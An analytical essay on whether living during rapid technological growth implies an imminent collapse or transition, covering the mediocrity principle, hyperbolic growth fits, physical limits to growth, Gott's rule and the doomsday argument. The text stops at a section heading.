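# Does accelerating technology mean that a civilisation is near a decisive transition or collapse? The argument from being typical

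## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The argument from typicality in time is an attempt to infer something about a civilisation's future from when its members live. Human technology and output have grown far faster in the last few centuries than in the many thousands of years before, and growth that fast presumably cannot go on for long. So it seems a little odd that we live during it. One explanation is that few people like us will come later. Versions of this reasoning appear in astronomy, cosmology and philosophy, usually in discussions of life on other planets or how long humanity will last.

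Some terms first. An *acceleration phase* is a period in which a civilisation's technology or economy grows much faster than in most of its past. When growth stops it may leave a *plateau*, a long period of roughly constant population and technology. *Collapse* means extinction, or a lasting loss of population and technology. A *transition* is a change after which there are few or no observers of our kind, though intelligence of some kind continues. With these in hand, the argument runs:

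1. Humanity is a typical civilisation, and we are observing it at a typical moment.
2. We observe fast technological growth.
3. Such growth is brief compared with the time a civilisation could last.
4. If a long plateau full of observers like us usually followed, most observers like us would live on the plateau, and a typical one would see no fast growth.
5. So probably no such plateau follows, and the phase ends soon, in collapse or in a transition.

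A box of tickets illustrates the inference. Suppose the box holds a hundred white tickets and one red one. If you draw a ticket without looking, you should bet that it is white, because you have no reason to think your ticket is unusual. Now suppose you don't know whether you are drawing from this box or from one that holds only red tickets, and you draw a red ticket. That result is 101 times more likely with the all-red box, so it is strong evidence that you drew from that one.

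Red tickets stand for years of fast growth and white tickets for years on a plateau. To put made-up numbers on it, let an acceleration phase last 300 years and let the plateau, if there is one, last 30,000 years with the same population. Someone who starts out 90% confident that a plateau follows, and who treats the present as a random draw from the whole span, should revise that confidence by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

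P(plateau | fast growth) = (0.9 × 1/101) / (0.9 × 1/101 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.08

Confidence in the plateau falls from 90% to about 8%. If the plateau would have lasted three million years, confidence falls below a tenth of one per cent. The argument counts more heavily against longer and more populous futures, which makes it interesting but also causes most of the suspicion about it. The arithmetic is only as good as the assumption that living at a certain date is like drawing a ticket, and nobody saw a draw take place.

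We can't infer from the calculation how the phase will end. The red ticket is evidence against a large number of later observers like us, so it is compatible with anything that keeps that number small. That could be extinction in 2200, or a transition to minds so different from ours that they don't count as observers like us, which might be a very good outcome. It could also be a long future with a small population, since 80 million people over 30,000 years add up to the same number of person-years as 8 billion over 300. To forecast catastrophe from this argument, one would need further evidence that catastrophe is likelier than the alternatives.

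### The mediocrity principle

The argument first applies the *mediocrity principle*, also called the Copernican principle, under which we should assume, without evidence to the contrary, that we are a typical member of a suitable class. This is hardly controversial in the example of the tickets, because somebody actually draws one. The principle also covers cases where we know of no draw.

Vilenkin (2011), in *The Principle of Mediocrity*, gives an example of this kind. Guests arrive at a meeting of the Royal Society, and the organisers put a white or a black hat on each of them. With no mirrors, guests can't see their own hats, but each sees that 80% of the others wear white and 20% wear black. They don't know whether the organisers followed a system. Each guest must bet £100 on the colour of their own hat. If they all assume they are typical and bet on white, 80% win, compared with 50%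 if they all assume nothing and toss a coin. A guest who learns more should narrow the class of people they compare themselves with. For example, a woman who notices that most of the women have black hats should bet on black.

This is a decent argument for using the principle as a betting policy, and it works whatever system the organisers had in mind. But the guests can see the proportions by looking around the room, and only have to infer their own colour. In the argument about growth, we have to infer the proportions from our own colour, and we can't observe the people of the year 30,000 to check.

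Physicists also disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Vilenkin, a cosmologist at Tufts University, holds that we should assume we are typical of any class we belong to unless we have evidence that we are not. He reports an objection from the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, who hold that we should never assume this without evidence for it. There is very little evidence either way about whether our place in time is typical, so whichever side has the burden of proof will tend to lose.

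The principle sometimes gives the right answer from a single example. *Implication of our technological species being first and early* (Whitmire, 2017) cites pulsars, rapidly spinning stars that give off regular radio pulses. The first one found, in 1967, had a period of 1.3 seconds. Astronomers had nothing to compare it with, but anyone who guessed that this period was typical would have been right. The many radio pulsars found since have an average period of about 0.8 seconds, and 1.3 seconds is well within the normal spread. This is a fair test, but one success with stars doesn't show how often the method fails.

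In its oldest form, the principle is that our planet is not at the centre of anything and that our star and galaxy are not remarkable. Vilenkin (1998), in *Open Universes, Inflation, and the Anthropic Principle*, extended it from our position in space to the quantities we measure. On this view, the density of matter in our part of the universe, for instance, should be close to what most civilisations would find in theirs. He noted that Brandon Carter, John Leslie and Richard Gott had used a very similar approach to estimate how long our species will last. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, describes the broadest version, a wide Copernicanism on which our location in time, in space and in "abstract spaces" of physical, chemical or biological parameters is typical or close to it.

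*Generalised mediocrity* is a descriptive label for this wide version, which covers our moment in time and measurable features such as our rate of growth. It is not a theorem, and there is no proof that being ordinary in space makes us ordinary in time. Even the narrower cosmological versions are disputed. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* contains the complaint that there is no *a priori* argument for the principle, and *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) traces it to intuitions from controlled settings such as laboratory experiments, which may not apply to the whole universe.

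"Typical" should mean typical among the places where observers can exist, since we could not find ourselves anywhere else. This is different from a random location in the universe, which, as Ćirković points out, would almost certainly lie in the empty space between galaxies. The same applies to time. It is no surprise that we don't live in the first second after the Big Bang. If anything is surprising, it is that we live during fast growth and not in some other period that could equally well hold people like us.

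### From radio astronomy to cosmology

The idea entered the scientific literature through the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In 1961 the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner wrote in *Science* that we know nothing about other civilisations and must therefore rely on assumptions. His basic assumption was that anything that looks peculiar to us is one case among many, and probably average. In *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* (1973), he repeated that "most probably we are about average" and added that about half of all civilisations should be more advanced than we are.

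He was careful about how much this could show. In *von Hoerner on SETI*, an interview in *Cosmic Search*, he told Gearhart that one can do statistics with a single case if one knows the rules. A single case gives an estimate of the average but no estimate of the error. So our best guess is that we are average, but we have "not the slightest idea" how far out that guess may be.

Von Hoerner also thought that the technological period of a civilisation was limited. Time magazine reported his view that some civilisations had probably destroyed themselves in scientific warfare, while others had degenerated through the soft life that technology made possible. In the 1973 paper he allowed for a milder ending too, in which people simply lose interest in technology and put their main effort elsewhere. He supposed that the period lasts 100,000 years. With two billion habitable planets in the Galaxy,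 each going through one such period at some point in five billion years, that gives

2,000,000,000 × 100,000 / 5,000,000,000 = 40,000

technological civilisations at any one time. But he did not derive the 100,000 years from the assumption that we are average. He called it a free guess.

The two ideas are hard to reconcile. If technological periods last 100,000 years and civilisations are spread evenly through them, then a civilisation that has had electronics for about a century is among the youngest 0.1%, far from average. Either we are unusually early or the typical period is much shorter than von Hoerner guessed. He didn't pursue this point, but later writers did, and it is roughly the argument set out above.

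Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan took up the assumption of mediocrity in their book *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966). Whitmire cites the book, along with Vilenkin, as a source for the principle. In his opening chapter for Ponnamperuma and Cameron's *Interstellar Communication* (1974), Sagan wrote that the insignificance of the Sun naturally leads one to think that inhabited planetary systems are the rule, but he called this "a guess and not a scientific argument".

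Cosmologists made the principle quantitative in the 1990s. Some theories imply that there are many universes, or many regions of one, in which the constants of nature take different values. Vilenkin, in *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology*, proposed that we think of ourselves as a civilisation picked at random from all the civilisations in them. The probability that we observe a given set of constants is then proportional to how readily universes with those constants form, multiplied by how many civilisations such a universe produces over its entire history. He called this assumption the Principle of Mediocrity, though *Let's face it — we're mediocre*, an essay on the Science Musings site, credits the name to von Hoerner and Sagan.

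This method has a mixed record. The paper predicted an appreciable cosmological constant, the energy of empty space that makes the universe's expansion speed up, when many physicists expected the value to be zero. Astronomers found one of roughly the right size a few years later. But the paper also predicted that galaxies grew from "topological defects", such as cosmic strings, because the ripples left by inflation (the universe's very fast early expansion) would be much too weak. That prediction failed, and by 2011 Vilenkin was listing the ripples among inflation's confirmed predictions. He had warned in *Quantum Cosmology and the Constants of Nature*, from the same period, that predictions from mediocrity are "not guaranteed to be correct".

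### Typical of what?

Something is typical only relative to a group. The *reference class* is the set of observers, moments or civilisations of which we assume we are a typical member, and the choice of class can change the answer completely. The Sun is not typical of stars in general, since it is heavier than about 95% of them, but Whitmire notes that its mass is close to the most common one among stars whose planets could support technological life. Lacki (2021) explains in *The Noonday Argument* that a reference class of observers could include every sentient being that might exist, or only exact copies of you as you are now, and that there is no consensus on how broad it should be.

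The usual precise version of this reasoning is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), which says that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. SSA applies to individuals and Vilenkin's principle to civilisations, so they can give different answers. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* illustrates this with an experiment in which people belong to groups of 10 or of 1,000, with equally many groups of each size. A randomly chosen group is as likely to be small as large, but a randomly chosen person is almost certainly in a large group.

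The same thing happens with growth. Suppose ten civilisations of equal population each accelerate for 300 years, after which nine collapse and the tenth enters a plateau lasting 30,000 years. The typical civilisation is short-lived, but about 91% of observers live on the plateau, because the ten acceleration phases total only 3,000 years. Under SSA, we would have at least an even chance of finding ourselves in an acceleration phase only if no more than about one civilisation in a hundred reached a plateau. The word "usually" in the fourth step is too weak, because even rare plateaus would make our position unusual if they were long and crowded enough.

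Vilenkin remarked in a note that each civilisation might be weighted by its lifetime or its population, and that this would not change his conclusions about the constants of nature. The weighting matters a great deal here, because choosing a random civilisation does not pick out a time in its history. We need to choose a random person or a random moment before we can ask whether living through fast growth is surprising.

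Much rests on these choices, and people have drawn quite different conclusions from our place in time. Whitmire concludes that the end of the phase is near, because a typical technological species dies out soon after it acquires modern technology. The philosopher William MacAskill concludes that ours is probably not the most influential time ever, because that would be a very unusual time to be alive, though he allows that it may still be unusually influential. In *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, Ćirković and Balbi (2019) conclude that nothing follows, because we have no well-defined average over time to compare the present with.

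## The evidence that growth has accelerated and cannot continue

The argument requires growth to be much faster now than in most of the past, and to stay that fast only briefly compared with the time a civilisation could last. The first point is fairly secure in outline. Naudé (2026) estimates in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* that the world economy doubled about every 6,000 years for most of history before the Industrial Revolution. He finds that it grew by an average of 1.84% a year from 1750 to 2023, which doubles output about every 38 years. World output is now around seven hundred times what it was in the year 1, and most of the increase came after 1700. Economic historians have to guess many of the older figures because few reliable records survive, but only an enormous error could close the gap between 6,000 years and 38.

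The exact shape of the acceleration is much less secure, and it matters because some shapes come with a date attached. Under *exponential* growth, a quantity always takes the same time to double. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles every 35 years, whether it is small or enormous. Under *hyperbolic* growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity gets larger. The simplest case is

x = C / (t₀ − t)

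where t is the current date, and C and t₀ are constants. Here x doubles whenever the time left until t₀ halves. If t₀ is 200 years away, the next doubling takes 100 years, the one after it takes 50, then 25, and infinitely many doublings fit in before the date arrives. At t₀ itself the formula divides by zero, which mathematicians call a *singularity*. No population or economy can be infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to break down before t₀. An exponential trend has no such deadline, although it can run into physical limits.

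The usual explanation for hyperbolic growth is feedback. People have ideas, better technology lets the same land support more people, and those people have more ideas. The percentage growth rate then rises in proportion to x, which gives dx/dt = x²/C. In exponential growth, the rate r is fixed, so dx/dt = rx. If something weakens the feedback, the growth stops being hyperbolic.

### A population formula with a date

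In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They argued that a larger human population might be better at keeping itself alive, because people can communicate and band together against nature. They therefore let the growth rate in their model rise with population size, whereas biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle.

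They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve that fitted best. It was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7%. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. (The astronomer von Hoerner later suggested rounding it.) The trend also seemed remarkably stable. By the paper's reckoning, Charlemagne could have used the population evidence of his own day to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

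The date was much less precise than it looked. Its margin of error was five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the authors chose the day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The real uncertainty was larger than the margin of error. Readers can change the model's constants in an online demonstration, *End of the world in 2026?*, and a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits the data reasonably well. The margin of error only describes the uncertainty if the formula is right, and we can't tell from past data how long it will stay right.

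Von Foerster didn't expect an infinite number of people either, as *Time* reported when the paper came out. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026), which draws on his archive, describes him as a trained magician who became a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. MacEachern thinks his message was that people should lower the birth rate on purpose, because they are too good at escaping famine and disease for these to hold their numbers down. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, also takes the paper as tongue-in-cheek. The reasonable forecast from it was that the trend would break before 2026.

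The formula gives about 200 billion people for the start of 2026, but the actual number is a little over 8 billion, up from about 3 billion in 1960. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper appeared, and that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was then. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, dates the departure from the hyperbola to the early 1970s. Yet Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that population was still ahead of the formula's schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. Population had been above the curve, so for two decades slower growth only reduced that lead. Someone who checked the formula in 1990 would have found that it still fitted well, even though growth had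 stopped following the pattern nearly two decades earlier.

Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula does leave this out, but the paper's last section called for roughly halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family, and something close to this has happened.

Population growth may soon end. The United Nations projects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) describes a newer model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author, in which population peaks at only 9 billion in 2056 and then shrinks. Hyperbolic population growth therefore seems to be ending because families are getting smaller, with neither a collapse nor a transition so far. A long decline would still be consistent with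 the argument from typicality, which requires only that few people live later.

### Fitting curves to milestones

A population is at least something one can count. Several writers have fitted hyperbolas to the pace of history as a whole, and for this they first have to decide what counts as an event. Korotayev used a list of 27 milestones that Theodore Modis compiled and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made famous. It starts with the origin of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, and ends with the internet and the human genome. To get a rate of change at each milestone, Korotayev divided 1 by the number of years until the next one. The best fit was

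y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

with an R² of 0.9989. (R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.) He then repeated the exercise with a list of "biospheric revolutions" by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. The R² was 0.9991 and the singularity fell in 2027.

Korotayev admits that he had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov had chosen, described and dated their milestones, but the agreement between their results changed his mind. The two men worked without knowing of each other, shared no sources and produced quite different lists. They even date the Cambrian explosion of animal life differently, Modis to 430 million years ago and Panov to 510 to 590 million. Korotayev thought it unlikely to be an accident that two such lists gave the same curve and that von Foerster's population data then gave nearly the same date.

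The curve could also come from the way people choose events. Suppose someone picks events that are 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years old, perhaps because the recent past is more familiar and so seems more eventful. The gap after each event is half the event's age, so the rate of change is exactly 2 divided by the number of years before the present. This is Korotayev's formula, with 2 in place of 2.054 and the singularity at the time of writing. Modis's list is close to this pattern. With one exception, the gap after each of his milestones is between a third and three-quarters of the milestone's age. Two people who chose events this way would get the same curve from entirely different sources, and both curves would go to infinity at about the time they were writing.

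The high R² adds very little to the evidence that growth has accelerated. The rates in Modis's list range from one event in six billion years to one in 45 years, and over a range that wide, almost any list that gets steadily denser towards the present will fit a hyperbola very well. The acceleration may still be real, and the population data are better evidence for it because they don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones.

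The people who fit these curves also disagree about the date and what it means. Panov got 2004 using a different calculation on his own list. Kurzweil expects technology to start advancing much faster at his singularity. Korotayev thinks a long acceleration turns into a long slowdown around 2027 or 2029, and that this change began a few decades early, as it did with population.

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, fitted the same kind of curve to the last 40,000 years of technology. They divide this history into four "production principles", from hunting and gathering to a "scientific-cybernetic" era that began in 1950. Each principle has six phases, whose relative lengths stay roughly the same from one principle to the next. They measure progress by the number of phase transitions per unit of time, and their fitted curve has an R² of 0.99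 and a singularity in the early 22nd century. But they used their own theory to define the phases, identify the transitions and forecast future phases, so the good fit partly reflects the theory's internal consistency. The singularity date is also most of a century later than the ones Korotayev found four years earlier. They expect technology to speed up again after the 2030s and then slow down around the end of the century, as populations age.

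### The slowdown since about 1960

The world economy seems to have stopped growing hyperbolically at about the same time as population did. In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander plotted how long the economy had taken to double at different points in history. For thousands of years the doubling times got shorter, roughly along a line that would have reached zero in the early 21st century. Around 1960 they stopped getting shorter, and growth has been fairly steady since. Alexander attributes this to the feedback described above. New technology depends on how many people there are to invent it, so when population growth slowed, the economy stopped accelerating.

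One of Alexander's readers objected that the graph depended on its reference year. Alexander had measured time in years before 2020, on a logarithmic scale, so the ten years from 2000 to 2010 took up as much room as the thousand years from 20 to 1020. When the reader redrew the graph with 2050 and 2100 as the reference year, the last few points bunched together, and a straight line passed more or less through them. The reader also asked why Alexander had left out some of the data, including periods in which the economy shrank.

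The objection is right that the reference year affects how dramatic the break looks, because choosing that year amounts to choosing t₀. On a simple hyperbola that ends in 2020, the economy should have been doubling every five years by 2010, so steady growth falls far short. If the hyperbola ends in 2100, the doubling time in 2010 should have been 45 years, and growth of 2% a year is more than fast enough. But whatever the end date, the doubling time on such a hyperbola must fall by six months every year. It should have fallen by 25 years between 1960 and 2010, and it did not come close. The same break appears when doubling time is plotted against the size of the economy, which requires no reference year. Korotayev, working separately, puts the turning point for both population and output at 1973.

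We are therefore still in an acceleration phase, even though growth has not been accelerating for about half a century. It is also unclear when the phase began. Naudé dates it to 1700, the year from which a statistical test finds that output follows a power law. Alexander, drawing on the researcher Paul Christiano, argues that the Industrial Revolution did not break the trend and that a single smooth curve describes all growth up to 1960. If he is right, the usual figure of 300 years for the length of the phase depends on where people choose to start counting.

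Artificial intelligence could restart the acceleration, since machines that invent things might replace the missing people. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, November 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict unseen text. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. But *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both reports concern progress within AI, and a jump there could take years to affect the growth of the world economy, or might never affect it.

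### How long growth could last

Even steady growth runs out of room eventually. Holden Karnofsky, in his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*, imagined the world economy growing at 2% a year for another 8,200 years. Output would then be larger by a factor of

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

There are probably fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms in our galaxy, and nobody could travel beyond it in 8,200 years without going faster than light. So for growth to last that long, each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

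Economic output measures value, which can rise without using more atoms. A better medicine can be worth far more than a worse one that weighs the same. This is a fair objection to a material limit on the next few doublings, but I doubt anyone would rely on it for 230 of them.

Karnofsky's limit is 8,200 years away, which is a long time by ordinary standards but short compared with the 300,000 years that modern humans have existed, or the millions of years they might continue to exist. The argument from typicality uses this comparison with the lifespan of the species.

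A tighter limit comes from heat. Nearly all the energy we use ends up as waste heat, however cleanly we produce it, and a planet can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space. Naudé works through a version of this argument by the physicist Tom Murphy. Humanity uses about 18 terawatts of power (a terawatt is a trillion watts), and its use has historically grown by 2.3% a year. The Earth absorbs about 121,500 terawatts from the Sun. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so warming the surface from today's average of 288 kelvin to the boiling point of water, 373 kelvin, would require total heating to rise by a factor of

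(373.15 / 288.15)⁴ ≈ 2.81

That means about 220,000 terawatts of waste heat on top of the sunlight, or about 12,000 times what we produce now. At 2.3% growth a year, we would reach that level in about 414 years.

This is a crude model of the climate, but its answer depends surprisingly little on how much heat the Earth can tolerate. If the Earth could tolerate ten times as much waste heat, continued growth would use up the extra room in about a century. The growth rate matters more. Energy use growing at 1.84% a year, Naudé's figure for output growth, would take about 516 years to boil the oceans. To keep growing past this limit, the economy would have to move its energy use off the planet or grow without using more energy. Naudé doubts that efficiency can sustain growth for long, because a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information.

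Growth would stop long before the oceans boiled. Murphy, whom Naudé quotes, expects practical problems to come first and "our growth phase to end well within a few hundred years". Since growth has already lasted longer than that, he concludes that we are nearer its end than its beginning. He relies on physics alone, without assuming that we are typical.

Naudé also calculates that if an artificial superintelligence raised economic growth to 35% a year, the oceans would boil about 26 years later. He multiplies 35% by 0.9, to allow for energy use growing a little more slowly than output, and gets a rate of 0.315, but then mistakenly divides by 0.35. Dividing by 0.315 gives about 30 years, a figure he gives elsewhere in the paper. A bigger problem is that the 0.9 is a correlation, which measures how closely energy use and output move together, not how much extra energy each unit of growth requires.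 Boiling the oceans would also require building 12,000 times today's energy supply in three decades, on a planet that was already becoming unbearable. The calculation is better taken as a reason why growth of 35% a year couldn't last 30 years on Earth than as a forecast of boiling oceans.

Predictions that growth will reach its limits sooner depend on much more disputable models. The best known is from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study for the Club of Rome that simulated population, industry, food, pollution and resources together. It concluded that if trends continued unchanged, the planet would reach its limits within a hundred years. Naudé cites later updates which found that the world had followed the study's standard scenario fairly closely. But that scenario also starts with decades of growth, so a good match up to now is weak evidence for the collapse that follows, much as the population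 figures of 1990 were weak evidence for von Foerster's date.

Naudé goes further and suggests that civilisation may end when growth does. He bases much of this on an analogy with cancer, in which a tumour kills the patient once it reaches a certain size. But the physics implies only that the economy can't exceed a certain size, and an economy, unlike most tumours, can stop growing and survive. Naudé also estimates the time left from elapsed time and from birth order, using methods unrelated to heat.

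Growth could end in stagnation or collapse, and Karnofsky adds the possibility of an explosion, in which growth first becomes much faster and so reaches its limits much sooner. The limits don't rule out any of these outcomes. They set only a latest date for the end of growth, centuries or millennia away. An economy that stopped growing in 2100 and then stayed the same size for a million years would stay within all of them, but the argument from typicality is supposed to make such a long plateau improbable.

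## Estimating the time left from the time elapsed

Forecasts based on typicality alone have usually started from how long a thing has lasted so far. The best-known method requires no other information, which is its main attraction and also its critics' main objection.

### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had the idea in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall on holiday. The wall was then eight years old. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but no reason to think he had come at a special moment in the wall's history. He therefore reasoned that there was a 50% chance he was seeing it during the middle half of its life. That half starts when a quarter of the wall's life is over and its future is three times as long as its past, and ends when three-quarters is over and its future is a third as long as its past. He told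 a friend that there was a 50% chance the wall would last at least another two years and eight months but less than another 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

Gott published the general version in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose a thing lasts for a total time T, and its age when we observe it is t_past. If our moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in its lifetime, then the fraction r = t_past / T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The time left is T − t_past, so

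t_future / t_past = (1 − r) / r

This ratio is at least Y whenever r is no more than 1/(1 + Y), and the probability of that is simply 1/(1 + Y). Therefore

P(t_future ≥ Y × t_past) = 1 / (1 + Y)

This is *Gott's rule*. With Y = 1 it gives a probability of one half, so the median future is as long as the past. For a 95% interval, we leave out the first and last 2.5% of the lifetime, which is a fortieth at each end. If one fortieth has passed, thirty-nine remain, and the reverse holds at the other end:

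t_past / 39 < t_future < 39 × t_past

Gott took *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old, so the rule gave our species between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. He compared this with the fossil record, in which mammal species last two million years on average. Assuming only that we are a typical mammal species gives a forecast of between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. The upper limits nearly agree, but the lower limits differ by a factor of ten.

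### What the tests can show

Gott also tried the rule on shorter-lived things. On the day his *Nature* paper came out, he found out how long each of the 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway had been open. By the time of Gott (2007), *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, 40 had closed, all within the 95% limits. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and ran for another 10, while *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663. He did the same for the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. The rule was right in 295 of the 312 cases whose outcome was known, or 94.55%.

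This is almost exactly the predicted success rate. But the date of a physics paper has nothing to do with when plays open or leaders take office, so we should expect about 95% of the plays and leaders to be in the middle 95% of their runs or terms. The tests confirm that Gott picked a suitably random date, but they don't show how far to trust a forecast for a particular thing whose age we know. Gott notes that for people the rule works best in middle age, and less well for the very young and the very old.

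The forecasts are also very wide. The top of each 95% interval is 1,521 times the bottom, so many of the successes are easy to achieve. The physicist Carlton Caves made this complaint about *Cats*, for which the rule had forecast at least another 100 days and at most another 415 years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000) argues that the better test is the high probability the rule gives to very long runs. At the end of November 1999, when *Cats* had run for 6,263 days, the rule gave it a one-in-five chance of running for at least another 68 years. The show closed 285 days later, which is within the 95% interval and would count as another success.

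Gott wouldn't use the rule in some cases. For example, he wouldn't forecast the length of a friend's marriage from its age at the wedding, because the guests have come to see it begin. The rule requires that the timing of the observation be unrelated to the stage the thing has reached. A tourist at the Berlin Wall meets this condition fairly well. It is less clear whether someone who asks how long industrial civilisation will last meets it, since people may ask that question mainly at certain stages, such as once growth is fast enough to worry them.

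### Applying the rule to industrial civilisation

Naudé applies the rule to industrial civilisation anyway. He dates its start to 1700, which makes it 326 years old in 2026. Dividing and multiplying that age by 39 gives a 95% chance that it will last between 8.4 and 12,714 more years.

He then takes 6,500 years, about half the upper limit, as the average time for which civilisations stay technological. He uses this figure to explain why few of them would exist at the same time. But the midpoint of the interval is not an average. The rule gives a median of 326 more years, and the chance of lasting another 6,500 is only

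326 / (326 + 6,500) ≈ 0.048

or about 5%. Nor can he use the mean. Very long futures are improbable under the rule, but they are so long that the mean comes out infinite. The number of civilisations in existence at one time depends on their mean lifetime, so the rule gives Naudé no usable figure for his explanation.

Naudé also treats the upper limit as a limit on our species, and concludes that human history will probably end within 13,000 years. But people lived without industry for almost 300,000 years, and some might do so again. He therefore needs a separate argument that nobody would survive the end of industry.

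The answer depends heavily on where we start counting. With rounded ages, Gott's rule gives the following:

| Counting from the start of | Age in years | 95% interval for years left | Median years left | Chance of ending within a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 7,700 to 11.7 million | 300,000 | 0.03% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 308 to 468,000 | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| Industry | 326 | 8.4 to 12,714 | 326 | 23% |
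| Electronics | 100 | 2.6 to 3,900 | 100 | 50% |

These forecasts can all be reasonable if they concern four different endings, since people could lose electronics and keep farming. But they conflict if we expect one collapse to end all four at once, because the chance of that collapse within a century can't be both 0.03% and 50%. Assuming that our moment is typical doesn't determine which row to use, so a writer who wants to forecast an early end can choose something recent.

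### The doomsday argument

A *clock* here is the quantity we use to measure how much of history has passed, which can be births as well as years. In the *doomsday argument*, we infer from our place in the order of human births that the total number of humans will be smaller than we would otherwise expect. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed it in 1983, and the philosopher John Leslie developed and defended it.

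The inference works like the one from the box of tickets, but with numbers instead of colours. In an example Gott adapts from Leslie, one urn holds balls numbered from 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered from 1 to 1,000. If you pick an urn at random and draw number 7, the odds are 100 to 1 that you picked the urn with 10 balls.

For humanity, the number on the ball is your birth rank. About 117 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that you think two totals are equally likely, 200 billion humans and 200 trillion, and that you reason as if you were a random draw from all of them. The chance of having any particular rank is then one divided by the total, so the odds in favour of the smaller total are

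(1 / 200 billion) / (1 / 200 trillion) = 1,000

Your confidence in the smaller total rises from 50% to 99.9%. At today's rate of about 134 million births a year, people would reach that total in about 620 years.

The exact rank hardly matters here. The hundred-thousandth person born would get the same odds, because the odds depend only on whether the rank is below 200 billion. Everyone has a rank that low if the total is small, but only one person in a thousand does if it is large.

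Carter and Leslie's argument multiplies the odds you started with, so it doesn't produce a date by itself. If it favours the smaller total by a factor of a thousand, someone who began by thinking the larger total a thousand times more likely would end at even odds. One reply is that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This is the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), and it exactly cancels the shift towards the smaller total.

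Unlike the argument of Carter and Leslie, Gott's rule supplies its own starting probabilities. The philosophers Monton and Kierland (2006) point out in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* that the rule can therefore make people more optimistic, whereas Carter and Leslie's argument always favours an earlier end. For example, someone might see almost no hope of intelligent life lasting more than a million years. If it has already lasted 200,000 years, Gott's rule gives a 20% chance that it will pass the million.

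Naudé presents his own estimate as a version of the doomsday argument, but his calculation is really Gott's rule with births as the clock. He assumes an even chance that we are in the first half of all human births, so the median number still to come equals the number so far:

117,000,000,000 / 134,000,000 ≈ 873 years

The even chance comes from assuming that every birth rank is equally likely. Naudé instead justifies it by saying that more people are alive now than ever before, so a random human probably lives near the peak. That is a reason to expect to live in a crowded century, but it doesn't imply that half of all births are still to come. Naudé gives only the median, but the assumption of equally likely birth ranks also yields a 95% interval of about 22 to 34,000 years at the present birth rate.

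If population shrinks, the same number of births takes longer. Naudé uses a projection in which global fertility falls to the European level and population drops to 2.9 billion by 2200. If births then held steady at 31.9 million a year, the next 117 billion births would take about 3,500 years.

He concludes that a falling population delays the end of humanity, and that to survive another 10,000 years we would need to cut births to about 12 million a year. This treats an estimate of future births as a fixed supply. The method gives an even chance that no more than 117 billion people are still to be born, but it includes no mechanism by which reaching that number would cause extinction. Having fewer children may be wise or unwise for other reasons, but the calculation is no evidence that it would help humanity last longer.

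The estimate depends heavily on whether elapsed time is measured in years or in births. Measured in years, the median future of *Homo sapiens* is 300,000 years. Measured in births, it is 873 years. The first figure follows from assuming that the present is a typical year, and the second from assuming that you are a typical person. The two would agree if the number of births each year had always been the same. They differ because population has grown so much that a large share of all births fall in a tiny share of the years.

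### The prior inside Gott's rule

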